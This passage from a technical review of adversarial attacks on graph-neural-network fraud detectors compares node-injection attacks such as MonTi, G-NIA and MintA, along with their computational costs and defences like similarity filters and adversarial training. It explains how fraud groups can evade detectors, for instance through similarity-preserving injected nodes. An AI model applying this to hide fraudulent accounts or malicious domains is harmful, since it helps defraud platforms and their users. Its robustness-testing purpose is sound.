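| Detector | News: same architecture | News: GCN | Reviews: same architecture | Reviews: GCN | Insurance: same architecture | Insurance: GCN |
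|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 90.15 | 88.40 | 31.92 | 55.59 | 26.80 | 18.63 |
| PC-GNN | 90.12 | 89.36 | 69.93 | 94.21 | 20.64 | 19.78 |
| GAGA | 46.94 | 41.34 | 37.66 | 29.63 | 35.03 | 27.25 |

The GCN was almost as good a surrogate as the matching model on news articles, but it was usually worse on insurance claims. With the GCN as the surrogate on insurance claims, MonTi raised CARE-GNN's misclassification rate by only about two percentage points.

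On reviews, MonTi was surprisingly much more effective against CARE-GNN and PC-GNN when it trained on the GCN, which could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, than when it trained on a matching surrogate. CARE-GNN seemed almost immune with the matching surrogate, but training on the GCN nearly doubled its misclassification rate, from 29.79% before the attack to 55.59%.

One possible reason is that CARE-GNN and PC-GNN discard some neighbours. If the surrogate discards an injected node, that node may provide little or no gradient, so the generator doesn't learn how to improve it. A GCN uses every neighbour, so the generator always gets some gradient to learn from. Whatever the cause, an attacker with a more accurate copy of the victim isn't necessarily stronger. A tester should train the generator on several surrogates, including simple ones, and report the most damaging result.

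MonTi caused the highest misclassification rate of all the attacks in 25 of the 27 combinations of graph, victim and surrogate. In the other two, it trailed by less than a percentage point. G-NIA did better against CARE-GNN on reviews, and G²A2C, a reinforcement-learning attack, did better against PC-GNN on insurance claims.

These tests merge all edge types into one, although CARE-GNN can treat them separately. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026), in *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, kept the types separate and set how much of the attacker's budget a change to each type uses. Their attacker adds edges from each fraudulent node to existing nodes or deletes that node's edges to accomplices, without injecting any nodes.

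In one setting, the attack lowered CARE-GNN's AUC on the review graph only from 0.846 to 0.773. The AUC of R-GCN, a graph convolutional network with separate weights for each edge type, fell from 0.915 to 0.043, so it ranked almost every benign review as more suspicious than almost every fake one. But on a graph of companies suspected of financial fraud, the same attack cut CARE-GNN's AUC from 0.697 to 0.026. Between 70% and 91% of the fraudulent companies in that graph had no neighbours of a given type, so a single new edge determined everything the network received through that type. CARE-GNN's resistance to an attack on one graph is therefore weak evidence that it will resist the same kind of attack on another.

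### Removing parts of MonTi

Choi and colleagues also tested versions of MonTi with individual parts removed or replaced, using the news graph and a GCN surrogate. The table gives the percentage of targets misclassified.

| Version | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 48.02 | 55.62 | 21.68 |
| Features copied from random existing nodes | 78.18 | 77.81 | 25.70 |
| Random edges | 79.64 | 81.40 | 39.33 |
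| No vectors marking the three roles | 86.12 | 86.98 | 40.21 |
| No degree information | 87.33 | 88.06 | 38.40 |
| No candidates | 88.20 | 88.96 | 40.67 |
| Random candidates | 88.25 | 88.38 | 39.13 |
| Same number of edges for every injected node | 87.28 | 88.66 | 42.17 |
| Full MonTi | 88.78 | 89.90 | 43.70 |

With features copied from random existing nodes instead of designed ones, MonTi still achieved 74% of its full effect on CARE-GNN, but only 18% on GAGA. About three quarters of the articles in this graph are genuine, so most of the copies have a genuine article's features. An attacker could use such copies to make the injected nodes look ordinary, and a defence that searches for unusual features would probably miss them.

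With random edges, the attack also kept about three quarters or more of its effect on every detector. The tests don't include a version with both random features and random edges, which would show how much an attacker gains just from injecting about 50 nodes and 2,400 edges around a group of about 12. Part of the success that seems to come from MonTi's design may therefore come from the size of the budget.

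Flexible edge numbers added 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points. The full model misled GAGA on 43.70% of targets in this test and 41.34% in the main tests under the same settings, a difference larger than the gain from flexible edge numbers against GAGA. The gain may be larger on the insurance graph, where edges are scarcer.

Candidates made little difference to MonTi's attacks on CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, even though MonTi can use much of its edge budget on them. Without candidates, an average group has room for only about 1,930 edges, less than the budget allows, yet the attack came within one percentage point of the full version on both detectors. An attacker could probably do almost as much damage with far fewer edges. A tester can check this by lowering the edge limit while keeping the number of injected nodes the same.

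None of these versions tests the paper's two main ideas separately. Measuring the benefit of attention would require a version of MonTi that gives the injected nodes only an average of the targets. Measuring the benefit of generating features and edges together would require a version that generates the features before the edges, as G-NIA does. The experiments show that MonTi usually beats G-NIA, but not which of the many differences between them is responsible.

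Most later generators were built for other goals. *JANUS* trains its generator against a second network trained to recognise altered graphs, so that injected nodes and their edges blend in with the original data. *HeTa* (2025) trains on one surrogate and aims to transfer the attack to new models and new kinds of graphs, but it is designed to lower overall performance rather than mislead the network on a chosen group of nodes. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (July 2026) treats injection as a series of decisions and learns from the victim model's outputs on a limited number of queries, but it attacks only one target with one injected node.

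### Are larger fraud groups more dangerous?

Choi and colleagues divided the groups in the news graph into three categories and attacked each using a GCN surrogate. They measured a group's size by $B$, the number of distinct nodes among the targets and their direct neighbours.

| Detector | Size of the group | Before the attack | After G-NIA | After MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | $B\le 10$ | 48.04 | 49.17 | 58.69 |
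| CARE-GNN | $10<B\le 1{,}000$ | 51.30 | 56.47 | 83.39 |
| CARE-GNN | $B>1{,}000$ | 55.00 | 65.52 | 98.70 |
| PC-GNN | $B\le 10$ | 54.46 | 54.53 | 61.63 |
| PC-GNN | $10<B\le 1{,}000$ | 58.35 | 63.73 | 86.44 |
| PC-GNN | $B>1{,}000$ | 61.41 | 70.45 | 98.22 |
| GAGA | $B\le 10$ | 16.39 | 17.75 | 27.95 |
| GAGA | $10<B\le 1{,}000$ | 11.59 | 15.18 | 27.97 |
| GAGA | $B>1{,}000$ | 28.66 | 33.21 | 56.14 |

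MonTi raised CARE-GNN's misclassification rate by 11 percentage points for the smallest groups and by 44 points for the largest, where it reached an average of 98.70%. If every large group had twelve members, CARE-GNN would have misclassified all twelve in at least 84% of those groups.

But the budget also grew with group size. For the smallest groups, it was one injected node and at most nine edges. For the largest, it was at least 50 injected nodes and, if the members are well connected, about 2,350 edges.

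The budgets are arguably fair, because well-connected targets need more injected neighbours for the same effect. In a network that takes a plain average over a target and its neighbours, one node injected next to a target with nine neighbours contributes 1/11 of the new average, or 9%. For a target with 469 neighbours, the mean for this graph, 50 injected nodes contribute 50/520, or just under 10%. The attacker has about the same influence in both cases, so something other than influence per target would have to explain the difference in success.

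One possible explanation is that fifty injected nodes can have different features and connections, which makes it more likely that some get past a filter such as CARE-GNN's. This advantage would come from the number of injected nodes, so a small group with enough spare accounts would have it too.

Another is where the groups lie in the graph. Choi and colleagues built the news graph by keeping the 5% of edges with the most shared readership, plus any others needed to keep the graph connected. Articles with very few neighbours are probably in the graph because of those extra edges. Small groups would then consist mostly of articles on the graph's periphery, where a detector may behave differently for reasons unrelated to fraud.

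The measure of group size is also a problem because $B$ includes neighbours. A single fake article with 1,200 neighbours counts as one of the largest groups, while ten fake articles with no neighbours outside the group count as one of the smallest. The results therefore reflect how well connected the targets are at least as much as how many people or accounts work together.

The comparison with G-NIA is more informative, because both attacks had the same budget for each group. When they attacked CARE-GNN, MonTi's lead over G-NIA grew from about 10 percentage points for the smallest groups to 33 for the largest, which suggests that MonTi makes much better use of a large budget. Both attacks inject only one node for the smallest groups, so MonTi's lead there can't come from coordinating several nodes.

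Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim separate group size from resources more cleanly by fixing the average budget per member, while letting members divide the total unevenly. They prove that a group never needs a higher average budget than fraudsters acting separately would need to make a detector no better than one that ignores the graph.

Suppose flipping any target takes two edges and each member of a group can add only one. No member can succeed alone, but two who pool their edges can flip one of their two accounts, and twelve can flip six. Pooling raises the success rate from zero to 50%, whether the group has two members or twelve. Beyond that gain, a larger group benefits mainly because it leaves fewer edges unused and has more easy targets to choose from.

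This model leaves out the possibility that larger groups gain by sharing injected nodes, because each fraudster changes only their own edges. If many members share the same neighbours, a few well-placed injected nodes might reach all of them, so a larger group would need fewer injected nodes per member. Members in separate parts of the graph would not get this benefit.

A tester can measure the effect of group size by taking large groups and attacking random subsets of, say, 5, 10 and 20 members. Subsets of one group come from the same part of the graph, so their locations differ little. The tester should run each attack twice, once with the same total budget for every subset and once with the same budget per member. If the success rate rises with size even when the budget per member is fixed, larger groups are easier to attack for reasons other than the larger total budget.

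## What limits the computation as target sets grow

Four things can limit an attack as the number of targets grows: the number of possible edge placements, the computer's memory, the number of queries to the network, and the time needed to repeat the optimisation for every target set. An attack may do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, MintA needs few queries, while the reinforcement-learning attack G²A2C ran out of memory on graphs where other attacks needed only about 2 GiB.

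### Counting the edge placements

With ten targets, four injected nodes and one edge per target, an attacker can place the edges in $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ ways. Many of these placements are equivalent, because the injected nodes are interchangeable until the attacker gives them features. Until then, placements differ only in which targets share a node, which leaves 43,947 ways to divide the ten targets into at most four groups.

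For each division, the attacker still has to find good features. The optimiser that Tao and colleagues built before G-NIA took 1.17 seconds to design one injected node for one target. If it could handle a whole division in that time, trying all 43,947 would take about 14 hours. Each additional target multiplies the number of divisions by about four. With twenty targets there are 46 billion divisions, and trying them all would take about 1,700 years.

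Larger budgets make exhaustive search even less realistic. For an average group in YelpChi, a graph of reviews, MonTi chooses about 2,120 of 3,625 possible connections, and there are more than $10^{1000}$ ways to do so. MonTi avoids this search by scoring each connection separately, so it can miss connections that are useful only in combination.

### When the problem is easy

Suppose each target flips once it has a certain number of edges to injected nodes, the attacker knows that number, and edges to one target don't affect any other. The attacker then only has to sort the targets by the number of edges they need and attack them in that order, starting with the fewest. No other plan can flip more targets with the same number of edges, because flipping any $k$ targets takes at least as many edges as flipping the $k$ that need the fewest. For example, if five targets need 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5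 edges and the attacker can add seven, the attacker can flip the first four.

When targets share neighbours, starting with the targets that need the fewest edges may not flip the most targets. Suppose two targets need one edge each and four others need three each, but those four are all neighbours of the same account, and linking three injected nodes to that account flips all of them. With a budget of three edges, an attacker who starts with the two easiest targets flips only those two and has one edge left over, while using all three edges on the shared account flips four. The edges needed for a set of targets therefore can't be found by adding up what each target needs alone, because the same edges can flip several targets. Targets can also interfere with each other, since edges that flip one may increase the number another needs.

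The difficulty is confined to targets that are close together. If a target set consists of several clusters, far enough apart that no new edge affects two of them, the attacker can work out how many targets each cluster would yield for each number of edges, and then divide the budget. Let $g_i(e)$ be the most targets the attacker can flip in cluster $i$ with at most $e$ edges. The best total for the first $i$ clusters with $j$ edges is

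$$V_i(j)=\max_{0\le e\le j}\big(V_{i-1}(j-e)+g_i(e)\big),\qquad V_0(j)=0$$

For twelve clusters and a budget of 100 edges, this means filling in a table of about 1,200 entries. Random targets on Cora are mostly far apart, so this comes close to solving the whole problem. But a fraud group whose members share many neighbours may form a single cluster, in which case the formula doesn't help.

### Worst-case hardness and the cost of a typical attack

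Choosing which shared neighbours to use includes maximum coverage as a special case, so finding the best attack is NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, so a particular attack on a particular graph may still take little computation, and an attacker rarely needs the best one.

Suppose the accounts in the easy case are worth different amounts to the attacker. One account needs one edge and is worth 2, another needs three edges and is worth 5, and the budget is three edges. Starting with the account that needs the fewest edges now gives a total of 2, when 5 was possible. This is the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard, but the proof relies on enormous budgets. With a budget of 100 edges, the attacker can solve it exactly with the same kind of table as before.

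An operator therefore can't rely on NP-hardness for protection. NP-hardness does limit what a tester can conclude, because a computationally feasible search usually isn't guaranteed to find the best attack.

### Where the memory goes

Memory is a particular problem for attacks that change edges between existing nodes. The insurance graph, LifeIns, has 122,792 nodes and therefore about 7.5 billion pairs of nodes. Storing one four-byte number per pair takes 28 GiB, more memory than many graphics cards have.

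Geisler and colleagues avoid this by optimising only a random block of possible edges at a time. After each round, the attack keeps the edges in the block that look useful and replaces the others with new random ones. The memory for edge weights then depends on the block size rather than the number of node pairs. But the attack may never consider the best edges. On LifeIns, 500 blocks of a million pairs would cover at most 7% of the possible edges, so the method depends on many edges being good enough.

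Injection attacks have far fewer edges to consider. Nineteen injected nodes, the average budget on LifeIns, have about 2.3 million possible edges to existing nodes, which take only 9 MB to store. The memory problems of injection attacks come mostly from the optimisation.

G²A2C builds the altered graph step by step and learns from how the network responds. Choi and colleagues attribute its memory use to storing complete sequences of injections. G²A2C ran out of memory against all six networks on the news and review graphs, but only against GAGA on the insurance graph, although that graph has over seven times as many nodes as the news graph. This is probably because the attack budget was smaller on the insurance graph, averaging 19 injected nodes and 130 edges per group, compared with 52 nodes and 2,356 edges on the news graph.

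Injecting nodes one after another causes memory problems when a model has to learn from the whole sequence. Choi and colleagues ran into this when they made G-NIA inject nodes sequentially, so they had it generate all the nodes at once. TDGIA also injects nodes in sequence, but it needed only 2.4 GiB on the news graph because it finishes each step before starting the next.

MonTi's memory use depends on the number of nodes in its transformer, because each node attends to every other. For $m$ targets, $\alpha$ candidates and $\Delta$ injected nodes, the number of attention weights grows with

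$$(m+\alpha+\Delta)^2$$

An average group on the news graph has 12 targets, 128 candidates and 52 injected nodes, so each attention head in each layer computes 192² = 36,864 weights. If MonTi included the whole graph, the attention weights alone would take about 24 GiB. With the limit on candidates, its peak memory use was 6.2 GiB, compared with 13.1 GiB for G-NIA.

This limit doesn't help with very large target sets. Even if the number of candidates stayed at 128, 100 times as many targets and injected nodes would require about 1,160 times as many attention weights. An attacker could split the targets into smaller groups, but would have to check that the separate attacks still work in the same graph.

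### How many queries an attack needs

Wang and colleagues give a formula for the number of queries Cluster Attack uses on each graph. With four injected nodes, the totals are:

| Graph | Targets | Formula | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | (10 + 4) × 1,433 | 20,062 |
| Citeseer | 10 | (10 + 4) × 3,702 | 51,828 |
| Reddit | 16 | 16 × 1,500 + 4 × 750 | 27,000 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 16 | 16 × 4,000 + 4 × 2,000 | 72,000 |

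The number of queries grows only linearly with the number of targets, but each query can be slow. On a real platform, the attacker may have to edit a fake account's profile and wait for the network to score the targets again. At one query per minute, 20,062 queries take about two weeks.

The attacker could save queries when the targets are far apart and one query returns the scores of several targets. With an injected node next to each of four targets, the attacker could test four changes at once. Finding the ideal features for ten targets would then take three batches of 1,433 queries instead of ten. This wouldn't work well for a connected group, because the attacker couldn't tell which change had affected which score.

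An attacker who trains a surrogate model doesn't need more queries as the target set grows. Nazzal and colleagues used the same 600 queries for 50 domains and for 1,000. However, the attack may not transfer well from the surrogate to the real network.

### Running time with MintA

Nazzal and colleagues measured how long MintA took to calculate the feature changes for groups of different sizes, once it had a surrogate:

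| Domains | Total time (seconds) | Time per domain (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 22.1 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 28.4 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 94.7 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 284.8 | 0.28 |

The MintA paper describes the growth in running time as linear, but attacking 20 times as many domains took 68 times as long, possibly because larger groups have more connections between their members. MintA combines a separate eigenvector for each neighbour, and if the code recalculates them each time, the work grows with the number of connections. Calculating each domain's eigenvector once and storing it would avoid this, as long as the messages it depends on stay the same.

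The computation for a group of 1,000 domains took less than five minutes, and memory use stayed at about 65 MB. Renaming the domains and changing their IP addresses would probably take the attacker much longer.

### Searching again or training once

In 2021, Tao and colleagues compared the running time of a trained generator, G-NIA, with that of their optimiser. On the Reddit dataset, G-NIA took 0.0025 seconds to attack a single target, while the optimiser took 1.17 seconds. The whole test set took G-NIA 5 seconds and the optimiser 2,333 seconds. These figures exclude G-NIA's training time, so G-NIA is faster overall on this test set only if training takes less than about 39 minutes.

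Tao and colleagues left the optimiser out of their tests on groups of three because of how much computation it needed. But Citeseer had only about 116 test groups, so even at 20 seconds per group, the Citeseer test would take under 40 minutes.

Choi and colleagues timed five attacks, with a GCN as the surrogate and GAGA as the victim. The table gives the times in seconds, including training.

| Attack | News: training | News: attack | Reviews: training | Reviews: attack | Insurance: training | Insurance: attack |
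|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-NIA | 14,757 | 123 | 7,574 | 57 | 1,348 | 11 |
| TDGIA | – | 9,874 | – | 1,397 | – | 3,171 |
| Cluster Attack | – | 3,686 | – | 1,158 | – | Over 5 days |
| G²A2C | Out of memory | – | Out of memory | – | Out of memory | – |
| MonTi | 1,581 | 119 | 1,365 | 53 | 140 | 14 |

MonTi was the fastest overall on the news and insurance graphs. On the review graph, it took 1,417 seconds in total, slightly longer than TDGIA and about 20% longer than Cluster Attack.

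Training MonTi saves time only if there are many groups to attack. Choi and colleagues' analysis by group size covers 909 groups on the news graph. If the attack times in the table are for the same groups, TDGIA took about 11 seconds per group, Cluster Attack 4 and MonTi 0.13. MonTi's total time, including training, would then be lower than TDGIA's after about 150 groups and lower than Cluster Attack's after about 400. A fraud gang that only wants to hide its own accounts would get a result sooner from either of the older attacks, though on this graph the result would usually be much worse.

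Developing an attack may also take longer than the training times indicate. Choi and colleagues searched over 48 combinations of settings for MonTi. If 1,581 seconds is the time for one combination, trying all 48 on the news graph would take about 21 hours.

Cluster Attack failed to finish on the insurance graph within the five-day limit because the graph's features are discrete, so the attack has to test them one at a time. With 1,611 features, an average group of five or six targets requires almost 9,000 calculations just to find the ideal features. On the other two graphs, the features are continuous and the attack can follow a gradient. The failure therefore reflects how the attack searches discrete features, and is little evidence of how well clustering scales.

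### Shortcuts that replace the search

AFGSM, from 2020, replaces most of the search with a closed form, a formula that gives the answer directly. The linear surrogate from earlier sections shows why this is possible. If the attacker sets binary feature $i$ of injected node $u$ to 1, the targets' scores for their desired wrong classes rise, relative to their correct classes, by a total of

$$\sum_{t\in T}[\hat A^2]_{tu}\,(W_{ic_t}-W_{iy_t})$$

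where $y_t$ is target $t$'s correct class and $c_t$ the desired wrong one. Once the edges are in place, each feature's contribution is independent of the others. An attacker who can set 20 features simply picks the 20 with the largest positive totals.

The formula works for the plain sum of the margins, so it has the same weaknesses as that objective. Clipped margins have no such simple formula, because the features the attacker chooses determine which targets still contribute to the objective.

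AFGSM uses approximate gradients to rank both edges and features in this way. In Tao and colleagues' tests, it took 0.027 seconds per single target, about 11 times as long as G-NIA but with no generator to train. They also adapted it to groups of three targets:

| Graph | AFGSM | G-NIA |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 63.22% | 63.51% |
| ogbn-products | 87.34% | 95.42% |
| Reddit | 51.86% | 92.62% |

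The two attacks performed about equally well on Citeseer, where the features are binary. AFGSM was designed for binary features, and it did worse on the other two graphs, where the features are continuous.

TDGIA shortens the search by injecting nodes in sequence and fixing the edges at each step. In a similar step-by-step search, an attacker who assigns ten targets to four injected nodes one target at a time compares four options per target, or 40 in total, instead of over a million possible assignments.

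The drawback is that an early choice may turn out badly. Suppose six targets have ideal feature values of 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, and each flips if it has an injected neighbour within 1.5 of its ideal. A first injected node with value 3.5 flips the four in the middle, but a second can then flip only one of the remaining two. If the attacker plans both nodes together, values of 1.5 and 5.5 flip all six. An attacker could reduce this problem by adjusting earlier nodes after adding later ones.

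### Which recent attacks optimise over a set

An attack that is fast on single targets may not be fast on a set. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* presents TIRBA, which attacks one target at a time. One network proposes the injected node's features and edges, and the attack receives a reward when the victim model's loss on the target rises. A second network estimates future rewards to stabilize training. With one injected node and one edge per target, TIRBA raised a GCN's misclassification rate on Cora from 19.80% to 63.80%, compared with 33.10% for G²A2C.

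To attack twelve accounts with TIRBA, an attacker could design twelve injected nodes separately and add them all to one graph, but would have to check whether they interfere with one another. A better approach would be to base the reward on all twelve targets together. Choi and colleagues did something similar with G²A2C, which was also built for single targets. They gave it the average of the targets' representations and scaled its bonus for successful attacks by the success rate over the whole group.

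PEANUT (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) optimises over many nodes at once, but its objective is the largest total change in the network's outputs over the whole graph, not over a chosen target set. It needs only one query, which returns the output $Z$ for every node, and it sets the injected edges according to the leading eigenvector of $ZZ^\top$. It does not train a surrogate or optimise repeatedly.

On PubMed, $ZZ^\top$ has 19,717 rows and columns, or about 389 million entries, but the attacker doesn't need to build it. If $v$ is an eigenvector of the much smaller matrix $Z^\top Z$ with eigenvalue $\lambda>0$, then

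$$ZZ^\top(Zv)=Z(Z^\top Zv)=\lambda Zv$$

so $Zv$ is an eigenvector of the large matrix with the same eigenvalue. PubMed has three classes, so the small matrix is only 3 × 3.

PEANUT lowered accuracy on Cora by 41.6 points when the injected nodes equaled 5% of the graph's nodes, compared with 16.0 points for TDGIA and 9.8 for G²A2C. At 1%, however, both of those attacks did more damage than PEANUT. PEANUT also relies on the network accepting edges with fractional weights. These results show that an attack that needs very little computation can greatly reduce overall accuracy, but not that it could hide a particular group of nodes.

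*GraphTextack* (2025) injects nodes into graphs whose nodes contain text, using an evolutionary search that repeatedly alters and selects candidate attacks. It too is designed to lower a model's overall performance rather than change its predictions for a chosen set of nodes.

### Why a failed attack doesn't show robustness

A successful attack proves that a network can fail within the given budget, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it can't, because a different search, other settings or more running time might succeed. For example, the GCN on the news graph seemed safe from TDGIA, but MonTi made it misclassify most targets with the same budget.

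The same attack can give very different results across studies. Choi and colleagues and the TIRBA paper both ran TDGIA against a GCN on PubMed, with one injected node and one edge per target. The misclassification rate was about 24% before the attack in both studies, but rose to 47.2% in the first and 70.0% in the second. Random injection gave 24.9% and 62.8%, respectively. Different data splits, trained networks or limits on features may explain this, but a tester who saw only the lower figures would have thought the network much safer.

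An attack that runs out of memory or time is not evidence that a model is robust. Kohli and Sikdar ran G²A2C only five times on Cora and Citeseer and three times on PubMed, instead of the usual ten, because it was slow. A real attacker might have more time, a larger computer or more efficient code. A tester should therefore report the running time, the hardware and whether the attack was still improving when it stopped.

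A tester can check the faster attack on small target sets. Five targets can be divided into at most three groups in only 41 ways, so the tester can optimise the features for every division and compare the best result with what the faster attack finds. If the faster attack often misses successful divisions of five targets, its failure on fifty is only weak evidence that no attack exists. Even this check can miss an attack, because the search for features is not exhaustive. Ruling out every attack within a budget requires a proof, which a certifier can obtain by solving or relaxing an integer program.

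## Testing defences that filter, detect or retrain

According to *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026), most defences for graph neural networks are heuristics that counter particular types of attack without guaranteeing the network's underlying robustness. The evidence for them therefore comes from tests, which usually attack either a single node or the whole test set. An operator worried about a group of cooperating accounts has to infer from these results how a defence would perform against an attack on a set of target nodes.

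### Removing edges between dissimilar nodes

Several defences rely on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. Papers, for example, tend to cite papers on the same subject. Wu and colleagues, who designed the integrated-gradients attack, also proposed GCN-Jaccard. For each edge, it divides the number of features that both nodes have by the number that at least one of them has, and deletes the edge if the result is below a threshold. GNNGuard does a similar check at each layer of the network, computing the cosine similarity of the two nodes' current vectors and filtering out messages from dissimilar neighbours.

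Injection attacks are particularly vulnerable to such filters. Chen, Yang and colleagues showed in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) that an attacker who optimises an injected node's features tends to move them further and further from the target's. An attacker who only adds edges between existing nodes can't do this, because those nodes' features are fixed. Chen and colleagues prove, for a linear network and under simplifying assumptions, that being able to choose features makes injection more effective than adding edges when there is no defence, but less effective against a suitable filter.

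Suppose each node has two features, and the network uses only the first, predicting fraud if its average over a node and its neighbours is positive. A target has features (0.6, 0.8), and the first feature adds up to 2.9 over the target and its neighbours. Connecting three injected nodes with features (−1, 0) to the target brings the sum to −0.1 and flips the prediction. But their cosine similarity to the target is −0.6, so a filter that removes edges between nodes with a similarity of 0 or less disconnects all three.

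The attacker can use (−0.6, 0.8) instead. The second feature has no effect on the prediction, but it raises the similarity to 0.28, so the defence keeps the edges. Each injected node now shifts the prediction less, so the attacker needs five instead of three.

The filter can force the attacker to inject even more nodes when there are several targets. Suppose a second target has features (0.6, −0.8) and the same sum of 2.9. Without a filter, the same three injected nodes flip both targets. With the filter, the five nodes that flip the first target can't be used against the second, because their similarity to it is −1, so the attacker needs another five, or ten in all. If the two targets had the same features, five would be enough for both. A similarity filter therefore makes it harder to share injected nodes among dissimilar targets, but gives much less protection to a group of similar ones.

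### Attacks that preserve similarity

Chen and colleagues built this kind of evasion into the attacker's objective. They measure the homophily of node $u$ by comparing its features with a weighted sum of its neighbours':

$$h_u=\cos\Big(X_u,\ \sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_jd_u}}\Big)$$

If $L$ is the loss that the attacker minimises, the new objective is

$$L-\frac{\lambda}{|V_{\mathrm{in}}|}\sum_{u\in V_{\mathrm{in}}}h_u$$

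A larger $\lambda$ makes the injected nodes more similar to their neighbours and the attack weaker against an undefended GCN.

The table gives percentage accuracy on the whole test set before and after TDGIA. The "filter" columns give the best result among several similarity filters. The "combined" columns give the best result among defences that add adversarial training, layer normalisation (which rescales each node's hidden values to a standard range) or both.

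| Graph | Filter: no attack | Filter: TDGIA | Filter: TDGIA with similarity term | Network that ignores edges | Combined: no attack | Combined: TDGIA with similarity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.74 | 83.44 | 56.95 | 61.75 | 87.29 | 79.45 |
| Citeseer | 74.85 | 74.76 | 60.91 | 65.55 | 75.87 | 72.51 |
| Computers (products bought together) | 93.17 | 88.32 | 74.77 | 84.14 | 93.32 | 90.42 |
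| ogbn-arxiv | 70.77 | 64.49 | 49.36 | 52.49 | 71.40 | 63.57 |

The ordinary TDGIA attack hardly affected the filtering defences on Cora and Citeseer. A version that preserved similarity reduced accuracy on all four graphs to below that of a network that ignores edges.

The combined defences lost only 3 to 8 points, but this probably overstates their robustness. The table shows whichever defence did best after the attack, and an operator couldn't have known in advance which one that would be. Chen and colleagues also computed the attacks on an ordinary GCN. In the tests they call targeted, TDGIA with the similarity term lowered the accuracy of the best combined defence on ogbn-arxiv from 72.09% to 42.53%. This drop may be larger because an attacker with fewer targets can use more of the budget on each.

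Later attacks preserve similarity in other ways. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* starts from the victims' features and limits how far the injected node's features can move from them. *JANUS* also matches the injected edges to patterns across the whole graph. TEANI, which Zhao and Zhang (2025) present in *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, selects features one at a time and is penalised during training for making a target differ from its neighbourhood. With one injected node and one edge, it raised a GCN's misclassification rate on Cora from 18.4% to 59.7%. But TEANI attacks one target at a time, and Zhao and Zhang didn't test it against any defence, so we don't know whether it would get past a filter.

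An attacker may not need a similarity term. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) describes an attack on networks that classify whole graphs, which injects real users from other graphs as nodes. No altered test graph had lower homophily than the lowest found among the training graphs, so a simple homophily check would have missed the attack. Features copied from existing nodes, which gave MonTi most of its effect on CARE-GNN, might also pass such a check, although a copy of a benign node could still look unlike a fraudulent target.

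Choi and colleagues note that fraudsters tend to connect to benign nodes to hide their activity. In fraud graphs, these filters may therefore delete genuine edges along with the injected ones, and it isn't clear whether that helps or harms the detector.

### MintA against graph cleaning and outlier detection

Nazzal and colleagues tested GCN-Jaccard against MintA, counting any domain that the defence dropped from the graph as malicious. MintA generally evaded the defence. GCN-Jaccard weakened MintA's edge changes more than its feature changes, as expected, since it works by deleting edges. The feature changes may even help edges between the attacker's domains survive, because they push those domains towards similar settings.

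Nazzal and colleagues also tried an isolation forest, an outlier detector that repeatedly splits the data at random feature values and flags the points that become separated from the rest after only a few splits. They altered the features of 100 of 4,000 nodes and set the forest to flag about 100. It caught two of the altered nodes, which is no better than chance, since flagging 100 nodes at random would have caught 2.5 on average.

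One likely reason is that MintA changes only five features per domain, and only to values that ordinary domains also have. Coordination may also help, because an isolation forest flags points that stand apart, and when an attack gives 100 domains nearly the same settings, each has many close neighbours. A detector for unusually similar domains, or for many domains renamed in the same week, might have done better. Nazzal and colleagues suggest using more information from domain name system logs, but they tested only the features, at one threshold.

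When a detector catches injected nodes, the operator can remove them and classify the targets again. A tester should therefore count a target as hidden only if the network still misclassifies it after this step. If the targets themselves are under suspicion, as in MintA, the detector must also have failed to flag them.

### Limiting the pull of each neighbour

A network can combine a node's neighbours in a way that extreme values barely affect, instead of deciding which neighbours to trust. Suppose a target and its four neighbours all have the value 1, and the attacker injects a neighbour with value −9. The average falls to −0.67, but the median stays at 1. Soft Median, the defence that Geisler and colleagues tested, uses a smooth version of the median so that gradients can pass through it during training.

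The median protects the target only while genuine values are in the majority. In this example, six injected neighbours would move the median to whatever value they share, which needn't be extreme. Connecting the same six nodes to eleven similar targets as well would let an attacker set all twelve medians with 72 edges in total.

In a GCN, an injected node has less influence on each target when it is connected to several, because messages are weighted by degree. An unweighted median gives the node the same weight however many targets it is connected to. The median therefore limits how far an injected node can shift each target without limiting how many targets it can affect. Weighting the median by degree, as a GCN weights its messages, would restore some of the protection against attacks that share injected nodes among targets.

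### Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training makes attacks part of the training process. At each step, the trainer attacks the current network and then adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to classify the altered graph correctly:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{G'\in\mathcal B(G)}\ \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(G')_i,\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal B(G)$ contains every altered graph that the budget allows, $f_\theta(G')_i$ is the network's prediction for node $i$, and $\ell$ is the training loss. All the terms use the same altered graph, so the inner problem is already a joint attack.

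Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, found that earlier tests of adversarial training were misleading. Researchers had included the test nodes and their unaltered edges in the training graph, so a network could achieve perfect robustness by memorising the clean graph and ignoring every change. Gosch and colleagues proved this and also trained a network whose accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant under severe attack. Most of the gains in one earlier study came from labels that a first network had assigned to the clean test nodes, rather than from training on attacks. Choi and colleagues also show the victim network the targets before the attack, so a defence tested in their set-up could benefit from the same flaw.

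The earlier attacks also limited only the total number of changes. Most nodes in Cora ML have fewer than three neighbours, so an attacker with no other limit can replace whole neighbourhoods. A network trained against such attacks may learn to ignore the graph almost entirely.

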